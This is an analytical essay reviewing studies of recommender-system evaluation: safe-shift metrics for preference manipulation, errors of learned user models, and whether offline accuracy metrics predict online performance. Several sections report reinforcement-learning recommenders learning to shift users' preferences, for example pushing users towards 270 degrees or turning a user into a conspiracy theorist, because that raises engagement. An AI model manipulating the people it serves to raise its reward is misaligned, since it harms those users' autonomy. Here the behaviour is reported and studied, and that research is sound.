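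The stray plus sign in the published pseudocode is almost certainly a misprint, and the reported results come from the correct version. By the same algebra, plus signs with the same weights would make the objective (5E − I − N)/3. A policy trained on that objective should score at least as high on it as one trained on engagement alone, but the penalised RL policy scores only 5.21 and the unpenalised one 12.87.

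For the penalised RL policy, the distance from the initial preferences is negative (5.28 − 6.21 = −0.93). Under the objective, this is better than zero, which is the distance if users never changed at all. Most people would take zero to be the best possible result for a measure of departure from the starting point.

The Sum's equal weights are a judgement call, but its full ranking of the policies would stay the same even if the safe-shift scores had much less weight. If each safe-shift score has a weight of w (1 in the Sum) and engagement keeps a weight of 1, the unpenalised myopic policy scores 5.71 + 4.00w and the unpenalised RL policy 7.49 − 1.17w. The myopic policy therefore scores higher once w exceeds about 0.34. The penalised RL policy overtakes the unpenalised one at a w of about 0.18 and the penalised myopic one at about 0.23.

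### Comparing the scores with the plots

Comparing the two unpenalised policies is a less circular test, since neither had a safe-shift score in its objective. The RL policy does worse than the myopic one on both safe-shift scores. Carroll and colleagues checked this result against their preference plots. The unpenalised RL policy moves users far from where they started and gathers them in one region, while the myopic policy has a similar but much smaller effect. Under the penalised RL policy, users stay closer to their initial and natural preferences.

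This is the only evidence in the experiment that doesn't come from the scores, and it is weak. The test of whether the metrics flag bad shifts (H1.1) depends mainly on whether they rank two policies correctly, which a useless metric would do half the time. The agreement between the two safe-shift scores adds less than it seems to, because the natural preferences start from the initial ones and drift only about 50 degrees, so a move to 270 degrees will score badly on both.

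The people judging the plots had also designed the metrics, and they report no blind ratings by anyone else. They were alarmed partly by how far users had moved from their starting point, which is close to what the initial-preference distance measures. Users gathering in one place is a more independent sign of trouble. But according to the appendix, natural shifts also end up mostly around a single peak, at 80 degrees, so gathering can't be bad in itself if natural shifts are to count as safe.

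No policy in the experiment produces a large change that its users would clearly welcome. The results therefore suggest that the metrics can flag unwanted changes, but they don't show how often the metrics would raise false alarms. Measuring that rate would require simulated users for whom some large changes are known to be good.

### What an oracle cannot look up

It is unclear what "known to be good" would mean here. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) describes the idea of penalising the wrong kind of shift as promising but its execution as lacking. Some people are glad that a recommender changed their tastes. Telling a welcome change from an unwelcome one requires knowing the user's *meta-preferences*, or preferences about their own preferences, such as wishing they didn't enjoy a film. One of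 the paper's two writers dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, so he would benefit from a recommender that gradually changed his taste. Both safe-shift distances could count that change as a departure from the safe shifts.

Ashton and Franklin add that most people are happy to change through learning and experience but object when someone else changes them without permission. The random-slate baseline partly captures this distinction because it removes the recommender's steering, but it can't show whether users gave permission.

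The simulated users in the 2022 experiment have no meta-preferences. An oracle with complete access to a user's internal state can report that the user has moved from 130 to 270 degrees, but there is no fact about whether the user minds. The experimenters could write meta-preferences into the simulation and usefully test whether the metrics track them, but they would have decided the right answers themselves. Even meta-preferences may not settle the matter, since Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could set out to change those too.

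Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that there is a more basic difficulty than missing data. In their main example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who never wants to see them now but always would if he became a conspiracy theorist. The reward for showing them is −100 by his present standards and +100 by his later ones, so over more than two steps, a system that maximizes the sum of his satisfaction at each moment will convert him.

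Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences prevents this, but it would also keep Bob a conspiracy theorist if he started out as one. These two scoring methods correspond to the first two columns of the 2022 table. Carroll, Foote and their co-authors compare eight objectives and find that each either risks unwanted influence or is so restrictive that doing nothing is often the only acceptable option.

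They also point out that changing the story without changing the mathematics can change which Bob people trust. The 2022 plots can be relabeled in the same way. On the political axis that Carroll and colleagues suggested, many users moving to one spot looks sinister. If 270 degrees stood for an interest in cooking at home, the same plot might look like a successful public health campaign. The true dynamics are the same under both labels, so the judgment of whether the shift is harmful must depend on something else.

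### Simulations held to the standards of experiments

Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Simulation as Experiment*, argue that simulations of recommenders should meet the standards of laboratory experiments, because researchers mostly use them, like experiments, to find out how one variable affects another. They think much of the field falls short. Their main example is four studies of filter bubbles, a term for people seeing an ever narrower range of content. Researchers attributed the bubbles to the algorithms in two of the studies and to the users in the other two. But some of the studies measured how similar one person's choices were over time, and others measured how similar different people's choices were, so it is hard to tell whether the studies disagree.

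A small coding choice can change what a simulation appears to show. Winecoff and her co-authors replicated two published simulations, including one by Chaney and colleagues that measured how much recommenders make similar users behave alike, compared with an ideal recommender that knows everyone's true tastes. The original code paired similar users according to the algorithm's estimates of their preferences. The replicators at first paired them by their true preferences, a difference of one line among hundreds. Every recommender made users behave more alike than the ideal one did under the original pairing, but two of the standard algorithms made them behave less alike when users were paired by true preferences.

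The 2022 experiment meets some of these standards. Carroll and colleagues state their hypotheses, vary the penalty and the planning horizon separately, and hold the rest of the set-up fixed. The experiment does less well on robustness, because it uses one environment, one starting group of users and one distance formula, which they say could easily be replaced by others. The ranking holds when the weights change, but the table doesn't show whether it would hold under a different formula. The wrong sign and the puzzling list of slates are also the kind of small defects that the replicators lost months to.

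Winecoff and colleagues answer much of the separate complaint that the simulated users are unrealistic. They distinguish simulations that imitate a real system from those that isolate a mechanism. The working model of San Francisco Bay that the US Army Corps of Engineers built in the 1950s to test a proposed dam is an example of the first kind. The engineers calibrated its water flows against measurements from the bay because their conclusions depended on the match. Thomas Schelling's model of segregation is an example of the second. It looks nothing like a real city, but it shows that a single simple preference about neighbours is enough to produce segregated districts, and its simplicity makes the result convincing. Adding realism to a test of this kind can make the mechanism harder to isolate.

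The oracle test resembles Schelling's model. It checks whether the metrics can separate two policies when the user model has no errors, and a circle with two peaks is a reasonable choice for that purpose. Carroll and colleagues' larger proposal, to forecast what a recommender will do to real users before anyone deploys it, is much more like the model of the bay and needs to match reality about as closely. *Studying the societal impact of recommender systems using simulation* (Lucherini, Sun and colleagues) similarly argues that simulations in general support claims about a model and not about a real platform, but that they isolate causes that are very hard to separate on a platform where users and algorithm change together.

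Earlier studies of the incentive to manipulate users also trained recommenders on fully specified users and relied on the same defence. Krueger and colleagues simulated news readers who become more interested in whatever topic they see, and who visit more or less often depending on how well it suits them. They stress that users' interests shift "by construction". They ran 20 trials with the outer training loop and 20 without it, using matching random seeds, and found that the loop made the shift larger and faster. The 2022 experiment should be read the same way, since its designers also built the manipulation in.

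*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* uses a centrist user, whose tastes the recommendations could not change, as a control. Its other simulated users become more partisan when they see articles from the opposing side. The trained policy spent the second quarter of each 30-step session mostly showing left-leaning users right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked, and then switched to left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. It showed the centrist user what that user already liked, which supports the claim that the policy was exploiting its influence over the others. The paper also uses a simple form of Q-learning that provably converges on the best policy, so that a harmless result could not be explained by a failure to learn. PPO has no such guarantee, so a stronger optimiser than the one in the 2022 experiment might find a different penalised policy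 with a higher Sum and worse-looking plots.

Carroll and colleagues' set-up has no counterpart to the centrist, but making the simulated users equally consistent everywhere on the circle would provide one. RL would then gain much less by moving them to 270 degrees, and its safe-shift scores should differ much less from those of the myopic policy.

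## What changed when the learned model replaced the true users

A platform can't train on ground-truth users or score with the true dynamics. Carroll and colleagues therefore repeated part of the experiment with the learned user model replacing the true users in training, scoring, or both. They did this only for the long-horizon policies, penalised and unpenalised, not the myopic ones.

### Four policies, each scored twice

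There are four policies, trained either on the true users or in simulation, with or without the penalty. Each gets both an oracle evaluation and an estimated one, and the scores are again averages over 1,000 histories.

| Policy | Scored with | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised, oracle training | True dynamics | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
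| | Learned model | 5.58 | 1.28 | 2.05 | 8.91 |
| Penalised, oracle training | True dynamics | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |
| | Learned model | 5.42 | 5.57 | 3.88 | 14.87 |
| Unpenalised, trained in simulation | True dynamics | 6.40 | −1.24 | −1.83 | 3.36 |
| | Learned model | 6.49 | −0.80 | 1.48 | 7.17 |
| Penalised, trained in simulation | True dynamics | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 | 15.52 |
| | Learned model | 5.78 | 4.94 | 4.41 | 15.15 |

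Each policy's two rows differ only in how Carroll and colleagues scored it, so subtracting the first from the second gives the model error. Comparing policies across the true-dynamics rows shows how training in simulation affects the people who use the recommender. A platform working alone would see only the learned-model rows for the two policies trained in simulation, with sums of 7.17 and 15.15.

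Carroll and colleagues report the scores but not the differences between them, so the errors, gaps, percentages and correlations from here on are calculated from those scores. A few of the paper's printed sums differ from the total of their parts by up to 0.03, which is too little to affect any of the comparisons.

### Training in simulation kept most of the benefit

The penalised policy trained in simulation scores a Sum of 15.52 with the true users, only 0.53 below the penalised policy trained on them. The unpenalised oracle-trained policy scores 6.33, so penalised training in simulation achieves 95% of the improvement from penalised training on the true users (9.19 compared with 9.72). This is good evidence for H2.2, the hypothesis that training in simulation can still curb unwanted shifts.

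The task may have been easy, though. All the users start near 130 degrees and drift towards 80 if left alone, so a policy that always showed one slate centred near their starting point would probably score fairly well on both their initial and natural preferences, even if it had learned very little about the dynamics. Scores for a few fixed slates would show how much of the 15.52 depends on what the policy learned from the simulator.

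The unpenalised policy loses more when it trains in simulation. Its engagement with the true users falls from 7.49 to 6.40 and its Sum from 6.33 to 3.36. The Sum equals three times engagement minus the two safe-shift distances, which add up to 16.15 for the oracle-trained policy and 15.87 for the one trained in simulation. The two policies take users about equally far from the safe shifts, and the Sum is lower because engagement is lower. The lower Sum therefore doesn't show that the policy trained in simulation is more manipulative.

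### Where the learned model's scores go wrong

| Model error (estimated minus oracle) | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised, oracle training | −1.91 | +1.36 | +3.14 | +2.58 |
| Penalised, oracle training | +0.14 | −0.64 | −0.69 | −1.18 |
| Unpenalised, trained in simulation | +0.09 | +0.44 | +3.31 | +3.81 |
| Penalised, trained in simulation | +0.30 | −0.67 | −0.02 | −0.37 |

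On the Sum, the learned model overrates both unpenalised policies and underrates both penalised ones, so it understates the benefit of the penalty. It estimates the benefit as 5.96 instead of 9.72 with oracle training, and 7.98 instead of 12.16 with training in simulation, a little under two-thirds of the true benefit in each case.

Most of the error comes from natural preferences, which the model also estimated least accurately for individual users in the earlier tests. For both unpenalised policies, the model overestimates the natural-preference score by more than 3 points over ten steps, or about 0.3 per step on a scale from −1 to 1. Under the true dynamics, the items these policies lead users to choose would suit the users' naturally drifted selves less well than their original selves, but the learned model wrongly predicts that they would suit the drifted selves better.

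The model may place users' natural preferences too near the items the policy promotes, or its forecast of those preferences may just be vague. A forecast spread evenly around the circle gives every item a score of 0. If a policy's early items suit users' natural preferences and its later ones clash with them, scoring against a forecast that grows vaguer over time will keep the early gains and lose most of the later penalties, which could turn a negative total positive. Step-by-step scores would help to separate the two explanations, as would scoring the items against the model's forecast for the whole population under random slates, which had looked accurate. These users all start in roughly the same place, so the population forecast should be a reasonable substitute for the individual ones.

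The engagement error of −1.91 is more surprising, because the network had done about as well as exact inference at this task on held-out histories. Here it underestimates the oracle-trained policy's engagement by a quarter, likely because this policy probably produces a sustained push in one direction in almost every history, and the held-out histories hardly ever included one.

If the simulated users follow this policy less far towards 270 degrees than the true users do, that would explain all three of its errors. The items it keeps showing them would suit their current preferences less well, which would lower engagement, and the items they choose would lie closer to their initial and natural preferences, which would raise the other two scores. This explanation assumes that estimated evaluation simulates the users' choices as well as estimating their preferences. A platform would have to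 simulate choices to score a policy before deployment, but Carroll and colleagues do not specify which histories they used for these scores. If they applied the learned model to histories from the true users, the mistake must lie in how the model infers preferences from choices.

The learned model underestimates both engagement and the distances, and these errors partly cancel in the Sum because the first lowers it and the second raises it. For the unpenalised oracle-trained policy, the distance from initial preferences falls from 7.57 under the true dynamics to 4.30 under the learned model, and the distance from natural preferences falls from 8.58 to 3.53. The combined distance falls by more than half, but the Sum is off by only 2.58.

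This matters if a platform uses the distances as an alarm, for example by investigating any policy with a distance above 5. Both of this policy's oracle distances exceed that limit but neither of its estimated distances does, so a platform relying on the estimates would not investigate it. The platform would still investigate the unpenalised policy trained in simulation, which has estimated distances of 7.29 and 5.01.

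An error that shrinks the penalty's estimated benefit is therefore harmless when testing whether penalised training helps, because it makes the estimate conservative. But the same error is dangerous when someone scores a manipulative policy alone, since it makes the policy look safer and there is no penalised policy for comparison.

### Did the policies stay in the same order?

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the estimated scores can differ from the true ones "somewhat substantially". They put more weight on the ranking of the policies, which they describe in their table caption as maintained by the estimates. In the main text they support this with a narrower example, in which the penalised policy trained in simulation outscores the unpenalised one on both estimated and true scores.

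The narrower claim holds, since the penalised and unpenalised policies keep their order under both kinds of training and on all four scores. The broader claim, which covers all four policies, does not hold.

Some pairs kept their order and others swapped because the order reverses only when the model errors differ by enough to outweigh the true gap. The table applies this ranking condition to two pairs of each kind.

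| Comparison | True gap | Difference in model errors | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, penalised minus unpenalised (oracle training) | +9.72 | −3.76 | +5.96 |
| Sum, penalised minus unpenalised (trained in simulation) | +12.16 | −4.18 | +7.98 |
| Sum, oracle-trained minus simulator-trained (penalised) | +0.53 | −0.81 | −0.28 |
| Engagement, oracle-trained minus simulator-trained (unpenalised) | +1.09 | −2.00 | −0.91 |

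The first two pairs keep their order because the penalty makes a large difference, not because the model errors are small. The errors would have to differ by more than two and a half times as much as they do to reverse either comparison. The true scores of the penalised policies in the third row are so close that a difference of only 0.81 in model error reverses their order.

Comparing the six pairs of policies on four scores gives 24 comparisons, which overlap because the Sum contains the other three scores. The learned model reverses the order in four of them. Two of these are in the table. In the third, the two penalised policies swap on natural preferences, where their true scores differ by only 0.14. In the fourth, the unpenalised oracle-trained policy scores below the penalised simulation-trained policy on engagement, although its true score is 2.01 higher. In all four cases, the error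 favours the policy trained in the learned model.

The two swaps in the table were predictable. If training finds the best possible policy, no other policy can beat it on the score it trained for, with the users it trained with. The unpenalised policies trained for engagement and the penalised ones, in effect, for the Sum. On its own training score, then, an oracle-trained policy should win with the true users and a simulator-trained policy should win with the simulated ones. Unless the simulator is accurate enough for the same policy to be best with both, the order has to reverse, as it does in the table. One should not expect an imperfect simulator to rank such a pair correctly when one of the policies was trained in it.

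*Autonomous Information Seeking* warns of a related problem, that a recommender may overfit to quirks of its simulator and get inflated offline scores. The two policies trained in simulation show almost no inflation on the scores they were trained for. The unpenalised policy has an estimated engagement of 6.49 against a true 6.40, and the penalised policy has an estimated Sum of 15.15 against a true 15.52. They rank first mainly because the learned model underestimates the scores of the oracle-trained policies. Carroll and colleagues would have found nothing wrong if they had compared only each simulator-trained policy's estimated and true scores on its own objective.

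They also describe the estimated and oracle scores as strongly correlated. Across the four policies, the correlation is 0.998 for the Sum but only 0.15 for engagement. Neither figure means much with four data points. On the Sum, the policies form a low-scoring pair and a high-scoring pair, so almost any model that can tell the pairs apart will produce a correlation near 1, even if it shrinks the gap between the pairs by a third and reverses the order within one pair.

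The swaps would lead a platform choosing among all four policies by estimated Sum to pick the penalised one trained in simulation and lose 0.53, or about 3%, compared with the best choice. If it chose by estimated engagement, it would lose 1.09, or 15%. Most platforms can't train a penalised policy on the true users, which is why they need the simulator, so they wouldn't face the first choice.

### The missing myopic policy

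Leaving out the myopic policies weakens the test of H1.2, the hypothesis that the metrics still flag unwanted shifts when computed with the learned model. The least circular evidence in the oracle test came from comparing the two unpenalised policies, myopic and long-horizon. Readers can't make the same comparison with the learned model because the published table has no estimated score for the myopic policy.

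The published numbers show how accurate the missing estimate would need to be. The myopic policy's true Sum is 9.69, and the long-horizon policy's estimated Sum is 8.91. The learned model would rank them correctly unless it underrated the myopic policy by more than 0.78. It underrates one penalised policy by 1.18 and the other by 0.37, so an error that large is possible.

The margin is even thinner for natural preferences. With the true users, the myopic policy scores 2.01 and the long-horizon policy −1.09, but the learned model scores the long-horizon policy at 2.05. To keep the order, the learned model would also have to overrate the myopic policy, by at least 0.05. It might well do so, because the myopic policy pushes users in the same direction, only less strongly, but the correct ranking would then depend on two errors partly cancelling.

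The evidence for H1.2 comes from comparing penalised policies with unpenalised ones. These comparisons are the easiest for an inaccurate model to get right, because the true gaps are so wide. They are also the most circular, because the penalised policies were trained to raise the score that separates them from the unpenalised ones. The paper discusses preference plots for the oracle-trained policies but not for those trained in simulation, so it offers no separate assessment of how the simulation-trained policies affect their users.

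### What the penalty seems to cost

A company deciding whether to adopt a penalised policy will also want to know how much engagement it would give up. In the oracle test, the loss was 2.21, or 30%. Under estimated evaluation, the same two policies score 5.58 and 5.42, so the loss appears to be only 0.16.

The estimate is much better for the pair trained in simulation, where the penalty's true reduction in engagement is 0.92 and the estimated reduction is 0.71. A platform that trained both policies in its simulator would estimate the difference between them fairly well, but its unpenalised policy would get less engagement from real users than it could have.

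Suppose the company already runs the unpenalised oracle-trained policy, tuned on live users, and wants to replace it with the penalised policy trained in simulation. The learned model predicts that both measures will improve, with engagement rising from 5.58 to 5.78 and the Sum from 8.91 to 15.15. With the true users, the Sum rises even more, from 6.33 to 15.52, but engagement falls 27%, from 7.49 to 5.48. Switching would be the right choice for users, but the company would be expecting engagement to rise slightly and might abandon the new policy when it saw the loss.

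Unlike in the experiment, a real company's log would contain many histories from the policy it was running, so its learned model should be more accurate about that policy. Adding histories from the unpenalised oracle-trained policy and refitting the model would show how much of the 1.91 error in engagement disappears.

### How firm the numbers are

Every standard error is again below 0.1, so the standard error of a gap between two policies is below about 0.14 if their histories are independent. This is too small to change the main results, including the swap between the two unpenalised policies on engagement. The penalised policies' swap on the Sum is less secure, because their estimated gap of 0.28 is only about twice that limit. The swap on natural preferences, where the true gap is 0.14, could be sampling noise.

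As in the oracle test, the standard errors leave out variation between training runs. This does not matter for testing whether estimated evaluation ranks these four policies correctly, since the test does not depend on how they were trained or whether another run would have produced better ones. But concluding that training in simulation worsens the Sum by 0.53 would require several runs of each kind, because a lucky run could easily account for a gap that small.

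The results from the learned model also depend partly on chance. A second model fitted to the same log might make different errors, and perhaps put the two penalised policies in the right order. Carroll and colleagues used three random seeds in their separate tests of how well the networks estimate initial and natural preferences, but the crossed table has no matching error bars. The table describes one learned model in one simulated environment, with the true choice rule supplied. A model that also had to learn how users choose would probably do worse.

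It is also unclear how fully the simulator replaced the true dynamics during training. The policies receive exact-inference estimates as inputs, and computing these estimates requires the true dynamics. The appendix makes no exception for training in simulation, so the policies may still have received them there, although according to the published algorithm the rewards and penalties in simulated training come from the learned networks. Carroll's list of publications links to no code for this paper that would settle the question.

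If the policies did receive exact-inference estimates of what users want, the simulator-trained scores describe something no platform could do. It is unclear whether this made the scores better or worse. Accurate estimates would help a policy when it served the true users. During training, though, exact inference would apply the true users' rules to simulated users who follow slightly different rules, so some estimates would be wrong. A cleaner test would give every policy only the slates and choices, or only the learned model's estimates.

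### Later experiments with part of the design

No later experiment appears to have repeated the full design, with both kinds of training and both kinds of evaluation, but some cover parts of it. *UserArena* covers evaluation by checking simulators against a live A/B test. It splits the same 10,000 simulated users evenly between the two policies in every simulator and divides the simulated effect by the real one, so a ratio of 1 is a perfect match.

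The same ratio can be calculated for the 2022 experiment. For the penalty's effect on the Sum, it is 0.61 with oracle training and 0.66 with training in simulation, close to the 0.713 of the most accurate simulator in *UserArena*. For the penalty's effect on engagement, the ratios are 0.07 and 0.77, respectively. So the same learned model can be nearly useless or fairly good at measuring the same kind of effect, depending on which pair of policies it scores.

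Two of the simulators in *UserArena* exaggerated the real effect, GPT-6-Sol by a factor of 1.576 and GPT-6-Luna by a factor of 2.154. A platform therefore can't correct its estimates by assuming that the true gap is always larger than the simulated one.

*World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains a recommender with 1.7 billion parameters in simulation, using rewards from a larger learned model of user engagement. It compares those rewards with real users' ratings in an Amazon film dataset and finds a correlation of 0.70. This is a useful test of the engagement model on items that people have already rated, but it doesn't show how people would respond to the items the trained recommender selects, or whether the recommender would still beat its rivals with real users. The 2022 learned model also did well on held-out histories from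 its log, but then underestimated a new policy's engagement by a quarter.

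## Ordinary recommender metrics tested where the truth is known

Before 2022, researchers had used simulated users to separate a metric's errors from errors in its data for accuracy metrics rather than safety metrics. Most academic work compares recommenders by *offline evaluation*. The researcher hides part of a log of past interactions, trains each recommender on the rest, and checks how well it recovers the hidden items. *Precision* is the share of recommended items that are relevant to the user, and *recall* is the share of relevant items that appear in the list. *Reciprocal rank* is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant item, and *nDCG* gives more credit for relevant items near the top.

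These scores depend on knowing which items are relevant, and a log shows only some of them. If a recommender recommends a game that a user would love but has never come across, the evaluation counts it as a miss.

### Complete preferences, mostly hidden

To find out how much this matters, Tian and Ekstrand (2020), in *Estimating Error and Bias in Offline Evaluation Results*, generated the full set of items each simulated user likes and then made only a subset visible, as purchases or ratings would. They held out 20% of each user's visible items as test data and gave the rest to the recommenders. They scored each list of 50 recommendations twice, against the test data and against the full set of liked items. Since the formula and the recommendations are the same both times, the difference between the two scores comes only from the missing data. This difference corresponds to model error in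 the tests of safe-shift metrics, although there is no learned user model here.

Their simulation makes assumptions about what people like and which of those likes are visible. In one preference model, users tend to like popular items, but knowing that a user likes one item doesn't help predict whether they like another. In the other, tastes are correlated, so people who share some favourites tend to share more. The visible items are either a uniform random sample of the liked ones or a sample weighted by popularity. Tian and Ekstrand tuned all four combinations to imitate film ratings from MovieLens, digital music ratings from Amazon and game purchases on Steam. They ran each experiment 100 times.

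One of the recommenders tested, called Oracle, has access to users' complete preferences and recommends only items the user likes. Another, Popular, recommends the best-selling items to everyone. Oracle gives the test a right answer that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement, because no recommender can have higher precision on the complete data. An evaluation that ranks Popular above Oracle is therefore wrong, unless the two have equal precision on that data.

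An invented example shows how this mistake can happen. A user likes 200 games. The log contains 20 of them, 16 in the training data and 4 in the test data, which leaves 184 liked games outside the training data. Oracle picks 50 of these 184 at random. Popular's list of 50 has 20 games the user likes, including 2 of the 4 test items, because the log favours popular games.

| | Oracle | Popular |
|---|---|---|
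| Precision, complete preferences | 100% | 40% |
| Precision, test data | 2.2% | 4% |
| Recall, complete preferences | 27% | 11% |
| Recall, test data | 27% | 50% |

The test data understate precision for both Oracle and Popular, but by far more for Oracle, and they overstate Popular's recall. If the visible items were a uniform sample, Popular's list would contain 0.43 test items on average. Its recall would be measured correctly, at 11%, and Oracle would score higher on both measures.

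The simulations produced errors in the same directions. Recall was unbiased under uniform sampling and too high under popularity-weighted sampling. Precision and reciprocal rank were generally too low, often by a lot, and more so for Oracle than for Popular. Tian and Ekstrand write that an experiment would therefore overestimate Oracle's advantage, but the errors they report imply the opposite. Underestimating the better recommender by more shrinks the measured gap and can reverse it.

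The next table gives the percentage of runs in which Oracle scored higher than Popular on the test data, for four of the conditions with popularity-weighted sampling.

| Simulated data | Precision | Recall | Reciprocal rank | nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, independent tastes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MovieLens, correlated tastes | 100 | 100 | 89 | 100 |
| Steam, independent tastes | 100 | 5 | 0 | 85 |
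| Steam, correlated tastes | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

On the Amazon data, Oracle won at least 99% of the time under every combination. Whether offline evaluation can identify a perfect recommender therefore depends heavily on how people's tastes relate to one another, which a log does not directly record.

The MovieLens zeros are less worrying than they look because correlated tastes fitted those data better than independent tastes did. The two recommenders also seem to have been nearly tied on the complete data, since Oracle won on recall in only 58% of runs with independent tastes and uniform sampling, where recall is unbiased. The Steam result is more worrying because independent tastes with popularity-weighted sampling gave the best fit to Steam, the only one of the three datasets that Tian and Ekstrand believed nobody had pruned. They call this their most realistic scenario, but its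 mismatch with the real data was still on average about 6.6 times the smallest they could achieve by fitting each statistic separately.

### Repairs, and a check with real preferences

The same simulation can test proposed repairs. Some researchers rank each user's test items against a random sample of other items instead of the whole catalogue. Ihemelandu and Ekstrand (2023), in *Candidate Set Sampling for Evaluating Top-N Recommendation*, point out that full-catalogue scores also suffer from missing data, so they can't serve as the standard for judging sampled scores, which is how critics of sampling had used them. In 500 simulated runs, full-catalogue nDCG and reciprocal rank scores were too low for every algorithm, and sampling brought them closer to the true values. The algorithms stayed in the same order, but the error in nDCG varied between them, so it would not cancel in a comparison.

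Two proposals from 2026 would use language models to supply the missing preferences. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Reliable and Explainable Offline Evaluation in Top-K Recommendation* (2026) aims to find a stand-in for users' true preferences that gives the same scores as the true preferences would. *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (2026) takes a similar approach. If these methods work, they will reduce the error from missing data, but they also reintroduce a learned user model, which has its own errors. A simulation with complete preferences could test whether the methods remove more error than they add.

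The most direct recent follow-up, *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand, 2026), replaces simulated preferences with unusually complete data from real people. It ranks recommenders by ordinary offline evaluation and again by the more complete data. For MovieLens, 51 users had said how interested they were in films pooled from several algorithms' recommendations. For KuaiRec, a short-video dataset, 1,411 users had watched nearly all of 3,327 videos.

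Parajuli and colleagues compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when every pair of recommenders is in the same order and −1 when every pair is reversed. On their main MovieLens target, finding films of great interest for a list of ten, the best evaluation design reached a τ of 0.29, which means it ordered about 64% of pairs correctly, ignoring ties. The highest τ for any MovieLens target was 0.43, or about 72% of pairs. On KuaiRec, every design ordered more pairs wrongly than correctly, with τ between −0.17 and −0.59.

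No ordinary design ranked the best recommender on the main MovieLens target higher than 23rd. This supports Tian and Ekstrand's concern that offline evaluation may overlook an unusually good recommender. However, missing data may not be the whole explanation. Parajuli and colleagues suggest that the KuaiRec results may also reflect their treatment of watch time as a rating and the lack of time order in the data, but they did not test these causes separately.

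### From offline scores to ratings in interaction

Tian and Ekstrand's users never respond to a recommendation. Krauth, Dean and colleagues (2020), in *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?*, let users and recommenders interact and tested whether offline scores predict the average rating that users give to recommended items. This test can expose metric error as well as data error, because a formula such as nDCG might fail to track satisfaction even with perfect data.

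The eleven recommenders tested ranged from random choice and popularity through nearest-neighbour methods and matrix factorisation to neural networks. One was an oracle that always recommends the item with the highest true rating at that moment. The oracle is myopic, so it may not be the best possible policy when tastes can change.

The recommenders faced six simulated environments:

- In *topics-static*, each item has one topic and each user has a fixed liking for each topic.
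- *Topics-dynamic* starts from the same preferences but lets them change.
- *Latent-static* represents users and items as lists of numbers, and *ML-100K* does the same with values fitted to MovieLens data.
- In *latent-score* and *beta-rank*, both from earlier studies, users know part of an item's value and choose from a slate.

Krauth and colleagues drew an offline dataset for each environment, tuned and scored the recommenders on it, and then ran them with simulated users, retraining them as ratings came in. Both nDCG and the error in predicted ratings were predictive of the average user rating in all six environments. Beyond a certain point, though, a better nDCG brought little improvement in ratings.

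This is more encouraging than Tian and Ekstrand's result, but the two are compatible. Krauth and colleagues sampled user–item pairs uniformly for the offline dataset to isolate the effects of interaction, which also removed the popularity bias behind the Steam failure. A platform's log isn't sampled uniformly, so their correlations show how well offline metrics can do with unusually good data.

There were still exceptions. AutoRec, a neural method, began barely better than random choice but quickly matched the best recommenders once it could train on responses to its own recommendations. LLORMA, a factorisation method, did better from the start than expected from its offline score. Its nDCG rose to 0.948 when it trained on all 100,000 initial ratings instead of the 80,000 available during offline testing.

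Krauth and colleagues kept the initial preferences, offline data and tuning the same in the two topic environments, so comparing them showed the effect of changing preferences. In topics-dynamic, seeing an item raises the user's liking for its topic by a fixed amount *a* and lowers their liking for each of the other K − 1 topics by *a*/(K − 1), within limits. Users also get bored and give lower ratings if they see one topic too often.

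TopPop, which recommends the items with the highest average ratings to everyone, had an nDCG close to that of random choice. It still improved greatly over time with these dynamics switched on, but did no better than random with them off. By contrast, CF-NADE, another neural method, did significantly better when preferences were fixed. Because the offline data were identical in both settings, no offline score could have predicted both results.

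The choice of online target matters too, because one offline metric can predict two online measures in opposite directions. Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, ran a live test at the online retailer OTTO with about 26.5 million impressions. They split users into five groups and served them all with one model, but weighted clicks and orders differently in each group. A 1% increase in recall went with a 0.9% higher click-through rate but a 0.2% lower rate of orders per click. Some conflict was to be expected, since the test varied a trade-off between clicks and orders.

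### Is failure in simulation stronger evidence than success?

Krauth and colleagues argue that success in simulation doesn't justify claiming that a recommender will work in the real world, but that failure is strong evidence that it won't. They compare a recommender that fails in simulation to a learning algorithm that can't fit a toy problem. Deffayet, Thonet and colleagues (2024) similarly say in *SARDINE* that their simulator can't guarantee live performance but can catch fragile methods before a live test.

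The argument depends on how often good and bad methods pass. Suppose 95% of methods that work in reality pass a simulated test, and so do 60% of those that don't. If we initially give a method an even chance of working, a pass raises that to 61% and a failure lowers it to 11%. Failure is much more informative because good methods rarely fail. If only 50% of good methods and 40% of bad ones pass, a pass raises the chance to 56% and a failure lowers it to 45%, so the two results are about equally informative.

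A good method can fail in a simulation that lacks something the method relies on. In topics-static, the environment draws each user's liking for each topic independently from the same distribution, so no topic is more popular than another except by chance. TopPop fails there because it relies on differences in popularity. This does not mean popularity is useless on a real platform, where some items appeal to more people than others.

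Krauth and colleagues partly answer this objection by limiting their claim to general-purpose methods. Researchers design these without a particular platform in mind, so they should work in many environments. For more specialised methods, a failure is strong evidence only if its cause is also likely to exist in reality.

Whether a test evaluates a learning method or a finished policy also matters. *Offline Evaluation of Reward-Optimizing Recommender Systems* (Aouali, Benhalloum and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two uses of simulation. In the first, which resembles a software test, researchers check whether a method can learn from simulated data, then retrain it on real logs. A method may pass this test and work well in reality even if the simulation is inaccurate. In the second, researchers find a good policy in a simulator fitted to real data and deploy that policy directly, which requires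 an accurate simulator. A failure caused by the simulator's inaccuracy is then weak evidence about the policy.

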